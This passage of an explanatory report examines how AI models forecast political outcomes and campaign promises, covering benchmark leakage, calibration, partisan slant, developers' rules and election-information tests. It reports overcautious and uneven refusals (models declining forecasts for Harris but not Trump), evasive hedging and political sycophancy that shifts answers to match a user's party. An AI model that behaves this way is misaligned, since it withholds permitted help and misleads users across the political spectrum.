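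The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose a researcher in 2025 reuses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the researcher can know the answer in 2025 only if it is "no". A model that knows the date of the test can work this out without any skill at forecasting.

Search makes the problem worse. Researchers usually limit results to pages from before the question opened, but websites update old pages and add links to new stories. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested this filter on 393 resolved questions. Google returned at least one page with major information from after the cutoff for 71% of them, and at least one page that gave the answer outright for 41%. One page from 2016 had a sidebar about a North Korean missile launch in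 December 2023, which was the subject of the question.

They then measured the effect on 93 questions for which Google had returned the answer. An AI model scored 0.108 when it read the pages with the strongest leaks, 0.242 when it read only clean pages, and 0.244 when it read none. So the leaks made the model look excellent, although without them it was barely better than always saying 50%. The clean pages hardly helped, which suggests that a model needs more than search to forecast well.

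On live questions, the system has to answer before anyone knows the outcome, so the answer can't have leaked to it. ForecastBench and Metaculus both use live questions, so their results deserve more weight than claims based on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of earlier claims that AI had matched superforecasters, concluded that none had properly ruled out leaks and luck.

Even a live test can reward a lucky gamble if many of its questions depend on one event. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system forecasting American politics in 2025 from 2023, when each party seemed about equally likely to win the next presidential election. If the system assumes that one party will win and answers every question accordingly, it has a 50% chance of scoring very well, and it would then probably beat a well-calibrated system.

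### Too cautious or too confident?

The evidence on calibration is mixed. Li and colleagues found that the Claude models tended to give similar, hedged probabilities. But they also cite an earlier test with 300 questions from Kalshi, another prediction market, in which leading models were consistently overconfident and most did worse than the base rate. The models and questions differed, so no single correction would suit every assistant.

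By the algebra given earlier, saying 70% when the real chance is 90% worsens the expected score as much as saying 90% when it is 70%. An assistant that always stays near 50% withholds information, even though it may sound responsible.

Developers can reduce these errors by training models on resolved questions. One such model, in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), gave probabilities that were off by about six percentage points on average. Adjusting a model's final probabilities also helps, but it can make a comparison with humans unfair. *AI forecasting in 2026* mentions a system that beat the human crowd only after its forecasts were adjusted, while the crowd's were left unadjusted.

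Models also tend to make the same mistakes. In Li and colleagues' test, the correlation between different models' errors rose from 0.42 on older questions to 0.62 on newer ones, with most of the rise among the Claude models. If a user asks two versions of Claude and gets the same answer, the second adds little evidence that the answer is right.

### Do AI forecasts favour a party?

Few researchers have tested this directly, and most of the evidence comes from the 2024 US presidential election. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) compared AI systems' daily predictions of how many voters would view each candidate favourably with five polls. All nine AI set-ups that gave usable answers overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. Their median prediction was about 60%, which was 10 to 15 points above the polls. Errors for Donald Trump were smaller and went in both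 directions. Access to web search didn't reliably make the predictions more accurate.

Simulated elections showed a similar lean. In *FlockVote* (2025), models played voters in Georgia, and most of the models favoured the Democrats when given no background on the campaign. One simulated voter switched from Harris to Trump when only the order of the candidates' names changed. *A Large-Scale Simulation on Large Language Models for Decision-Making in Political Science* (2024) also reports a Democratic lean in swing states, and put Trump at 44% in Georgia, which he won.

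The error can also go the other way. *Matching-LLM* (2024), which ties its simulated voters to past election results, forecast a 52 to 48 Republican Senate majority for 2026, but the Democrats won the chamber. A simulation that relies on past elections may miss a swing against whichever party is in power.

A model's forecasts may also depend on the user's politics. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues asked 12 models more than 12,000 questions almost every day from July to November 2024. Adding a line such as "I am a Democrat" to a question changed every model's answers to some extent, and Gemini's changed most among those in the initial analysis. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) finds that newer models' political positions can still depend on what users say about themselves.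 Most of these questions weren't forecasts, so we don't know how much a model's probabilities would change.

Cen and colleagues also worked out which winner each model's predictions implied. Suppose a model predicts that 80% of Harris voters, 20% of Trump voters and 53% of all voters will give a certain answer in an exit poll. In a two-candidate race, those numbers are consistent only if Harris has 55% of the vote, because 0.55 × 80 + 0.45 × 20 = 53. The same model's predictions could imply a Harris win on one exit-poll question and a Trump win on another. The model therefore had no consistent forecast of the election, and a user's choice of question could have determined which candidate seemed to be ahead.

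The best evidence on economic promises concerns causal claims. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, took findings from economics journals on questions where supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different answers, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring. They asked 20 models to predict each study's finding. The models were right 70% of the time when the result suited the interventionist side and 60% when it suited the market side. The gap was largest in healthcare, at 20 percentage points, and only 1 point in trade. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were slightly better on results that suited the market side.

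Some of this gap could arise without any political preference, because 58% of the findings supported the interventionist side. A model that guessed at random but chose the interventionist answer 60% of the time would be right on 60% of the findings that supported that side and 40% of those that supported the market side. Whatever the cause, someone asking most of these models about a tax cut or a rent cap is more likely to get a wrong answer when the market side is right.

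None of these studies tests whether a current assistant changes its estimate of how likely a promise is to be kept when only the party's name changes. Until someone runs that test on a large scale, nobody can say whether today's forecasts are even-handed.

### Policies that never happen and distant outcomes

AI systems do not yet handle conditional forecasts as well as ordinary questions. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts around November 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters. Several companies already offer conditional forecasts as a feature.

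The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players build civilisations, to get around the lack of results for policies that nobody adopts. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they can't do with a tax law. This can show whether a system can tell the effect of a decision from the circumstances around it. But a system that does this well in a game with fixed rules may not do so in a real economy.

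Long-range forecasts have hardly been tested. The questions in Metaculus's spring tournament all resolved by May 2026, within about five months of its start. Like the Good Judgment Project's questions, they covered too short a period to show much about how well anyone can predict whether a pension reform will save money by 2040.

Some political questions are both conditional and distant. Bright Line Watch asked its experts how they would rate US democracy in 2032 after different results in the 2028 presidential election. On average they expected a rating of 72 if a Democrat won, 67 if a Republican without Trump's endorsement won, and 49 if a Trump-endorsed Republican won. At most one of these forecasts can ever be checked against a result, and not before 2032.

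## What are AI assistants told to do with such questions, and what do they do?

An AI model that can forecast well may not share a forecast with a voter who asks for one. Companies write rules for how their assistants should answer political questions, and Anthropic and OpenAI publish theirs at length. Neither set has a section on political forecasts or campaign promises, so their assistants have to apply more general rules about honesty, uncertainty and balance, which conflict for some forecasts.

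### Anthropic's rules for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its assistant, Claude. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, which means stating beliefs with as much confidence as it has and no more, even if this puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. Claude may therefore tell a user that an official growth forecast looks too high. Britain's budget forecasters repeatedly predicted a recovery in productivity that mostly didn't come, so an assistant that doubted those forecasts would often have been right.

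Askell and colleagues also reject "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or placate people. If Claude has looked into a promise and thinks it has about a 15% chance of being kept, replying "only time will tell" would break this rule. Claude can still reply "I don't know" when that is true.

Claude is meant to be seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. On political topics, it should lean towards giving balanced information, use neutral terms and generally not volunteer its opinions. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives.

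Their rule against deception covers statements that are technically true but create a false impression. An assistant could break it by answering just "true" when it means only that a candidate made a promise, or by quoting a budget projection without mentioning that it assumes current laws won't change.

Askell and colleagues compare Claude's answers to policies because they reach so many people. They suggest that Claude imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message, mainly to think about risky requests. The exercise also suits questions about campaign promises, because a candidate's supporters and opponents will both ask whether the candidate will keep a promise, and the honest probability is the same for all of them.

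Balance is a default that businesses building products on Claude can turn off, for example in an app for debate practice. But they can't have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. The debate app could produce a one-sided speech about a tax plan, but if a user sincerely asked about the plan's chances, Claude would still have to answer honestly.

### OpenAI's rules for ChatGPT

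OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "predictions of future states" among five sources of uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, it tells the assistant to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should affect what the user does. The rule covers forecasts that could change someone's vote.

OpenAI ranks the possible results from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
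4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

OpenAI's ranking doesn't settle when an assistant should decline to answer, because that depends on how much worse each result is than the one above it. Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that a bill will pass, a hedged right answer scores 1 point, and no answer scores 0. A hedged wrong answer could score either −1 or −2 and still fit the ranking. At −1, saying "probably" has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so it is better than declining. At −2, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so declining is better.

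The ranking also works poorly for forecasts because it treats each answer as right or wrong. If an assistant says a candidate is unlikely to keep a promise and the candidate keeps it, the ranking counts the answer as wrong but hedged. Even a perfectly calibrated assistant will regularly give such answers, so a Brier score over many forecasts is a fairer test.

By default, OpenAI also tells the assistant not to put numbers on its uncertainty unless the user or developer asks. It suggests phrases such as "I think" and "It might be" when the assistant has a leading guess that could well be wrong. Such wording keeps everyday answers natural, but "I think the bill will pass" could mean a 55% chance or a 90% chance. Sherman Kent's colleagues disagreed just as widely about what "serious possibility" meant. The rules allow ranges for uncertain quantities, so an assistant could volunteer that growth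 will probably be between 1% and 3%, but the user would normally have to ask for the probability that a bill will pass.

On contested topics, OpenAI says its assistant should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support when the question is factual, and should generally give context and different views without taking a stance when it is moral. OpenAI doesn't say which rule applies to a forecast.

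Its example about taxes shows why that matters. A user asks whether the government should raise taxes on the wealthy, and OpenAI's approved answer is that a rise can bring in significant revenue but could discourage investment and drive money abroad. Those are conditional forecasts without sizes or probabilities, which is reasonable when the question is what a government should do. If the user had asked how much revenue the rise would bring in, the same answer would be unhelpful, because economists can estimate that.

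In the closest example OpenAI gives of a prediction, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. In the approved reply, the assistant says it can't predict this but can offer some general advice. That makes sense, because the assistant knows almost nothing about her. It can find out much more about a politician's promise, so the example doesn't justify giving a voter the same reply.

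OpenAI also tells the assistant never to avoid a topic solely because it is controversial, since OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising topic as "itself a form of agenda". An assistant can still say it has too little evidence for an estimate, but it shouldn't decline just because the question is about an election.

Another rule is that the assistant should apply the same reasoning and standards to similar cases. In OpenAI's example, a mathematical proof gets the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. By the same logic, two identical promises should get the same probability of being kept whether a Democrat or a Republican makes them, unless the party affects the outcome, for instance because it controls Congress.

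OpenAI has since revised these rules. Its *Model Release Notes* announce an update on 18 August 2026 that clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This may help with loaded questions such as "Why will this budget cause a recession?" The announcement also mentions a new section on capabilities and limits and some smaller changes, but it doesn't mention objectivity or forecasts.

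Models may also behave differently from their published rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says the rules partly describe how its models behave and partly set a target. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about an earlier version, reports that models were following the rules significantly better than before but still had a lot of room to improve. Askell and colleagues accept that Claude may not always behave as they intend.

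### Google and xAI

Google's first approach, in March 2024, was to restrict its assistant, Gemini, from answering questions about that year's elections, according to a Guardian report that Parikh and colleagues cite. A blanket restriction like this treats a question about an election's date, which anyone can look up, the same as a question about its likely winner.

Google's models have since become more willing to answer. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a report from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), describes tests in June 2026 in which Gemini 3.5 Flash answered detailed questions about voting. The researchers used an API, a connection for software developers that may lack the consumer app's election safeguards, so their results don't show whether Google had lifted its restriction in the app.

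xAI, the company behind Grok, began publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The prompt for Grok's public replies on X told it to be extremely sceptical and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Like Anthropic's rule on calibration, this allows an assistant to disagree with an official forecast. But official forecasts are often among the best available, and a model that distrusts them from the start may depart from them without good reason.

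In July 2025 xAI added an instruction to Grok's system prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the line within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages. A company can change a system prompt overnight, so a test of Grok may be out of date soon after researchers finish it.

### Where the rules pull apart

Suppose one candidate says that a tax cut will pay for itself, and a rival says that rent control will produce more affordable homes. Politicians disagree about both forecasts, but economists mostly agree with one another. In 2012, the Kent A. Clark Center asked its panel of economists about a tax cut, and none agreed that revenue would be higher with the cut than without it. The same year, it asked about existing rent controls. Roughly four in five said these had not improved the supply and quality of affordable housing,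 and almost none said they had.

An assistant that follows the rule on calibration should say that both forecasts are probably wrong. If it follows the rule on balance instead, it might give each side's case equal space, which could lead a reader to think the chances are about even. Anthropic offers a way to resolve this conflict by asking for several perspectives only where consensus is lacking, but it doesn't specify whose consensus counts. The assistant can give a fairly plain answer on both forecasts if consensus means agreement among economists, but it could hardly ever give one if consensus means agreement among voters.

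OpenAI's wording has a similar problem. OpenAI tells the assistant to give each view space in proportion to its "acceptance and evidential support", but these can differ widely. Half the electorate may believe a forecast that few economists accept.

The rules are easier to reconcile if the assistant bases its forecast on the evidence and presents different views when it discusses what people want. It can say that rent control probably won't increase the supply of affordable homes, then explain that some people still support it because it protects existing tenants from sudden rent rises. It can also say that a tax cut probably won't pay for itself, then explain that some people support it because they want the government to take less of what people earn.

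Economists are sometimes divided on the forecast too, as they were in 2012 on whether a tax cut would raise GDP. When they are, calibration and balance both require the assistant to describe the disagreement.

There is often no expert view to report on a campaign promise. Supporters say they trust the candidate and opponents say they don't, but neither opinion is much evidence about whether the promised bill will pass. An assistant that gave only these two views would look balanced but leave out the most useful information, such as how often governments keep similar promises and whether the candidate's party has the votes to pass it.

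### The US government's rules for the AI it buys

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, about the language models that federal agencies buy. It doesn't cover the chatbots voters use at home, but companies sell agencies much the same models they offer the public, so the order could affect both.

The order contains two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model should answer truthfully when someone asks for facts or analysis, and should "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" means it should be nonpartisan, and developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

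The first principle requires a model to express some uncertainty in a forecast, because a forecast is a kind of analysis and information about an open question is always incomplete. The order doesn't explain how to do this, so a model could satisfy the wording by telling an official that "the plan may or may not raise growth", which gives the official no information.

In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued guidance telling agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to collect documents from vendors, such as usage policies and summaries of how the developer built and tested the model. Agencies must also make sure users can report bad answers. These steps may show what a developer intended, but they can't show whether a model's forecasts are well calibrated.

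The government also has a stake in some of the answers. President Trump's economic advisers projected growth of roughly 4% a year, far above the Congressional Budget Office's forecast. A well-calibrated model should call 4% unlikely, but its developer may worry that officials will see this as bias. Under the order, a vendor that loses a contract for breaking the rules must pay the cost of removing the model. That risk gives vendors a motive to soften unwelcome forecasts, but it is not evidence that any of them has done so. The same pressure could arise under a Democratic president, since Obama's advisers were also too optimistic about unemployment.

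### Refusals during the 2024 election

AI models treated the same request to forecast differently in the study that compared their predictions of the 2024 presidential candidates' favourability with polls. For each candidate, they had to divide 100% of voters between "favourable", "unfavourable" and no answer.

Parikh and colleagues excluded GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Pro for both candidates, and Claude 3 Haiku for Kamala Harris only. They dropped models that refused to answer as well as models whose answers they could not convert into percentages. Gemini consistently refused the question about Harris. Claude 3 Haiku often did too, though it gave usable predictions for Donald Trump. In one typical refusal, Claude 3 Haiku declined to speculate and said it aimed to avoid "making partisan predictions or influencing political outcomes".

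A user who asked Claude 3 Haiku about both candidates could therefore have received a forecast for Trump and a refusal for Harris. That was not even-handed, whichever candidate it helped. Parikh and colleagues suspect that such refusals came from safeguards that companies had deliberately added, and that the candidate's name may have affected them. Another possible explanation is that the model treated the question about Harris as hypothetical, because Anthropic released it in March 2024, four months before she became a candidate for president. A developer can thus end up with one-sided refusals without intending to.

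Models from the same company also behaved differently. When asked about Harris on 23 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that 42% of voters would view her favourably and 51% unfavourably, but added that the figures could change significantly before the election. This answer shows that a model could be cautious without refusing to give a forecast.

Gemini 1.0 Pro refused to make a prediction for Harris without internet access. With access, its predictions for her were among the closest to the polls. The refusal kept users from a forecast that the same model could make online, though the offline version might not have done well.

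Refusals also make it harder to compare models. Parikh and colleagues point out that the models willing to answer may be the more overconfident ones. If so, scoring only the questions they answer will make AI forecasts in general look worse than they are. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't describe current assistants.

### Tests before the 2026 midterms

ISD tested six newer models in June 2026, five months before the midterm elections. For each of ten states, the researchers wrote 15 routine questions about voting and five that contained false, misleading or disputed claims. They asked every question in English and Spanish and collected 2,400 answers.

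The routine questions covered topics such as registration deadlines and identification. In English, 71% of the answers to these questions were accurate and complete, with rates for individual models ranging from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models refuted 91% of the loaded questions in English. Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of the loaded questions and Gemini to 18%; no other model did so for more than 4%.

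Each model received only 50 loaded questions in English, so these rates represent 11 answers for Muse Spark, 9 for Gemini and at most 2 for any other model. The difference between Muse Spark and Gemini could easily be due to chance. The gap between Gemini and the other four models is more convincing, because Gemini's rate was also 18% in Spanish. An AI model sorted the answers, and the researchers checked 5% of them by hand.

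Frequent hedging is a fault only if the evidence supports a plainer answer. Some of the loaded questions have no clear answer. One asks how many elections in Texas have been influenced, undetected, by "ballot harvesters", people who collect others' ballots. An assistant can say it knows of no evidence for this, but nobody can count undetected cases. Only Grok refuted the claim in a question about North Carolina, where a real case of ballot harvesting in 2018 led officials to order a new election. De la Fuente and colleagues think models do worse on vaguer claims like these because they have fewer fact-checks to draw on. If they are right, assistants may also hedge more on predictions, which fact-checkers often avoid.

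Another loaded question is whether people would trust Colorado's results more if the state counted every ballot by hand. Answering it requires a conditional forecast, which can't be refuted in the same way as a claim about past fraud. An assistant that gave a careful, uncertain answer could have received the same "ambiguous" label as one that avoided stating a settled fact.

Almost none of the other questions are about the future. One is whether immigration officers will be at the polls in Arizona, which nobody could know in June. A similar question about Minnesota is whether such officers are *allowed* in polling places, which is a matter of law. ISD's results are therefore good evidence of how well assistants explain voting rules and handle false claims, but they show very little about forecasts and nothing about campaign promises.

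On routine questions, the models often had the opposite problem, giving definite answers about rules that had changed or that depended on the voter's circumstances. In Arizona, voters had five calendar days after the 2026 election to fix a problem with the signature on a mail ballot. Every model except Gemini gave an old deadline of five business days. ISD recommends that developers train models to express more uncertainty about rules that are conditional, recent or different from place to place. An assistant needs to hedge on the right questions, so making it hedge more in general would not solve this problem.

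Assistants also tended to leave out caveats when a subject came up indirectly. Utah asks voters to write four digits of an identification number on their mail ballots, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those nine explained the alternative. An assistant could omit a forecast's conditions in the same way. It might say "if Congress agrees" when asked about one promise, but leave it out when summarising a candidate's whole programme.

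The study has other limits. The researchers asked each model each question only once, and Muse Spark was the only model they tested in its consumer version. Anthropic and OpenAI worked with the nonprofit Democracy Works to improve their election information, and the June results may not fully reflect that work.

### When an assistant says it doesn't know

Models also differ greatly in how often they say they don't know something. Attia and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, asked seven models how much emphasis Japanese and South Korean party manifestos placed on various issues. The models chose from four levels, from "not really addressed" to "a core priority", and the researchers compared the answers with an academic database. This tested knowledge of documented facts, not forecasting. The models could not search the web and were told to say if they were not confident.

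The table shows three of the models. Claude said it didn't know far more often than any other model.

| Result | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly right | 21% | 25% | 26% |
| One level off | 22% | 31% | 44% |
| Two or more levels off | 3% | 44% | 25% |
| Said it didn't know | 54% | 0% | 4% |

Claude got nearly as many answers exactly right as Gemini did and made far fewer large errors. OpenAI ranks giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and by that ranking Claude's caution was mostly worthwhile. But a user who wanted at least a rough idea would have learned nothing from more than half of Claude's answers.

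The models did much better at comparing parties. When asked which of four parties emphasised an issue most, they were right 58% of the time, compared with 22% for always naming the same party. So an assistant may be able to say which party emphasises welfare most even if it can't say how much each party emphasises it.

When Attia and Chudziak gave the models the correct levels for all four parties and asked again, exact accuracy rose from 22% to 96%. The models could apply the scale but had lacked the facts. An assistant with web search could often find those facts in the manifestos instead of declining to answer. It would still have to make a forecast to say whether a party will do what its manifesto promises.

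## What makes an answer about a political prediction seem partisan?

An assistant can follow its company's rules on balance and still seem biased to many users. Whether an answer seems partisan is separate from whether it is accurate, and researchers can study it by showing people answers and asking what they think. So far, these studies have mostly used answers to questions about values, so their results may not apply to forecasts.

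### How Americans rate AI answers

In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. The subjects included tariffs, school vouchers and the death penalty. They then showed 10,007 Americans pairs of answers, without naming the models, and asked whether either answer was biased and in which direction.

Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models leaned towards the Democrats, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Republicans saw a stronger slant. They noticed a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats noticed a slant in the models of seven of them (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025).

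The slant varied a lot between models. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives average scores, where zero means no slant and negative scores mean a Democratic slant. OpenAI's o3 scored −0.17, and people saw a Democratic slant on 27 of the 30 topics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.02, and people saw a Democratic slant on six topics, a Republican slant on three and no slant on 21.

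The three researchers repeated the exercise with models released by late summer 2025. This time Grok seemed the most left-leaning, although its owner, Elon Musk, often complains about "woke" AI. Hall (2025) also reports in *AI’s Political Architecture* that Democrats and Republicans each rated answers that leaned their way more highly than their opponents did, but that both groups, and independents, gave their highest ratings to answers that seemed unslanted.

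Telling the models to be neutral reduced the slant that people, particularly Republicans, saw in their answers. The neutral answers gave arguments from both sides and used words such as "complex" and "balance" more often. That suits a question about the death penalty, where people may agree on the facts and still disagree about what matters most, but it works less well for many forecasts. An assistant may seem fairer if it calls the question of whether a tax cut will pay for itself "complex", but that answer leaves out that hardly any economists expect it to. Hall acknowledges that answers users think are neutral may not be factually correct.

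The length of an answer can also make it seem partisan. In 2026 the Washington Post tested six leading models, and most took left-leaning positions, according to the technology news site The Decoder. GPT-5.5 gave the most slanted answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. But the Post had limited answers to 30 words. When the test was repeated without that limit and the other style instructions, the share of GPT-5.5's answers with only left-leaning arguments fell from about 80% to 34%. A one-line answer about a forecast could likewise seem partisan because it has no room for the forecast's conditions or the other side's best evidence.

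These American studies measure slant between two parties, but an assistant can also favour one party over others on the same side. Miyazaki and Hall (2026), in *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, asked five models for voting advice during Japan's general election, using 36,300 invented voter profiles. All five tended to recommend the Communist Party to profiles with left-leaning views. Supporters of Japan's other left-wing parties could reasonably call that partisan, though a left–right scale would not show it.

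### Why both sides can see the same answer as hostile

People with strong views often think that a news report is biased against their side, even when their opponents think the same report is biased the other way. Psychologists call this the hostile media effect. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) describes the classic experiment, in which 144 Stanford students watched the same 36 minutes of American television news about the 1982 massacre of civilians in two refugee camps in Beirut. Much of the coverage was about whether Israel shared responsibility.

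| What the students thought | Pro-Israeli (68) | Neutral or mixed (49) | Pro-Arab (27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall bias (1 = against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

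Vallone and colleagues suggest two causes. Each side may compare the coverage with what it believes is true, so an even split of arguments seems unfair to someone who thinks the evidence is one-sided. The two sides may also notice or remember different things, which would explain why they disagreed about something as simple as the share of favourable references. The students who said they knew most about the crisis also saw the most bias.

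A forecast can seem partisan to readers whose own estimates differ from it, even if the assistant is perfectly calibrated. Suppose an assistant gives a candidate's promise a 15% chance of being kept. A supporter who thinks the chance is 60% will find the answer hostile, and an opponent who thinks it is 2% will find it too generous.

But complaints from both sides don't prove that an answer is fair. The neutral students also thought the news leaned somewhat against Israel, and on several questions their answers were close to those of the pro-Israeli group. Partisans don't always see hostile bias, either. The researchers found no general tendency to do so when they asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate articles after the 1980 election, perhaps because few of these people still felt strongly.

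The main result about AI models is that Democrats and Republicans mostly saw slant in the same direction. The hostile media effect can't explain this, because it would lead them to see slant in opposite directions. It may partly explain why Republicans saw more slant.

People may also judge a machine differently from a journalist. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* reports an experiment in which participants trusted human journalists more than AI ones but thought the AI ones were less biased. This perceived neutrality could make people more likely to believe a forecast, whether it is accurate or slanted. *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?* describes three experiments with 513 people, who relied on AI more when its bias seemed to match their own politics. A company that relies on complaints to detect bias will therefore hear mostly from users whose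 side its assistant disfavours.

### How much the assistant's reputation matters

People can find the same words more or less convincing depending on what they have heard about the assistant. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this on 2,144 Americans who held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. Each person had a short conversation with ChatGPT, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' position.

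Some people first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the other party. The strongest version included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning, and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, which is 28% less. The strongest warning also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34% to 22%. People who saw it stayed engaged, writing more and arguing more.

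A political label alone seems to do less damage. He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent*, built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot from the same model and had 705 Americans use them to check political headlines. Most people recognised which way the chatbots leaned, but both chatbots still changed how much people trusted the headlines. Political differences between user and chatbot had a clear effect only when a chatbot that seemed politically distant confirmed a true but unwelcome headline, in which case trust in the headline rose less.

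In the experiment by He and colleagues, participants saw a list of the news outlets each chatbot used, such as The Guardian or Fox News, while DiGiuseppe and Robison told people directly that the assistant was biased against them. An accusation of bias may therefore do more harm than a visible leaning. People in both experiments still changed their minds considerably, so an assistant doesn't have to abandon an accurate forecast just because some users distrust it.

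### Fact-checkers and their conservative critics

Republicans are more likely than Democrats or independents to see fact-checkers as biased. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2019), 70% of Republicans said fact-checkers tend to favour one side, compared with 29% of Democrats and 47% of independents. The survey is more than seven years old and can't show whether fact-checkers are biased, but an assistant that cites fact-checkers should expect some Republicans to discount its answer because it cites them.

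Some critics say fact-checkers seem partisan because of the statements they choose to rate. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, argues in *When Fact Checkers Stop Checking Facts* (2025) that rating claims that objective evidence cannot prove or disprove turns fact-checking into political commentary. One example is President Trump's claim in July 2025 to have stopped six wars, which PolitiFact rated "Mostly False". Saying that someone stopped a war requires judging what would have happened otherwise, and the institute regards any rating of that as an opinion. Forecasts of a policy's effects require the same kind of judgement, which is part of the older dispute over whether predictions can be checked at all.

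AEI also objects to fact-checkers who present expert opinion as fact. It says FactCheck.org relied on one economist's remark and some unnamed experts when it called Trump's case for tariffs on European goods misleading. If that is accurate, the criticism is fair, because a reader can't tell from "experts say" whether the experts are two people or nearly the whole profession.

AEI's remedy is too strict, though. The claim about six wars contains parts that anyone can check, such as whether there was fighting in each case and whether it ended. A checker can report those and say that the rest is an estimate. AEI has a stronger case when it says that checkers should admit what they can't test, which it expects to make them more credible. Researchers have tested versions of that idea.

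### What uncertainty does to trust

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues described five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on subjects such as immigration alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the figure was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and their source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is probably because a range looks like the result of careful work, while a vague warning only gives readers a reason to doubt the figure.

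The best evidence on how people respond to forecasts comes from weather research. Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc (2012) asked people to decide each day whether to treat roads against ice. Those who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who saw only a predicted temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. This may not hold for political forecasts, because people rarely have a partisan stake in whether roads freeze.

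An AI system that expresses uncertainty can help users even if they trust it less. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer medical questions with an AI search tool. When the tool began an answer with words such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and were less confident in it, but they got more questions right.

How confident a hedge sounds also depends on the language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how confident an AI seemed in answers with different hedges. Italian and Hindi speakers rated the least certain wording as more confident than other speakers did, and Japanese speakers rated the most certain wording as less confident. The study had at most ten people per language, so the exact sizes of these differences are unreliable. But a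 company that translates one set of hedges may make the same forecast seem bolder to some voters than to others, even within one country.

Declining to give a verdict also affects what people believe. In a study by He and colleagues, chatbots could label a headline "Unverifiable", which usually lowered people's trust in it. Trust in false headlines fell by 0.49 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.66 in the second. Trust in true headlines fell by 0.63 in the first experiment, in which people used both chatbots, but rose by 0.19 in the second, in which they chose one. The changes were not always statistically clear, but people seem to take the label partly as a sign that the headline is doubtful.

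Declining to judge one party's predictions while judging the other's is a form of partisanship, even if it is unintentional. If an assistant calls one party's growth forecast "unverifiable" but gives a probability for the other's, people may trust the first party less without any evidence against its forecast. Outright refusals can be uneven too. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) found that ChatGPT refused to generate content representing some mainstream perspectives.

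### When accuracy produces unequal numbers

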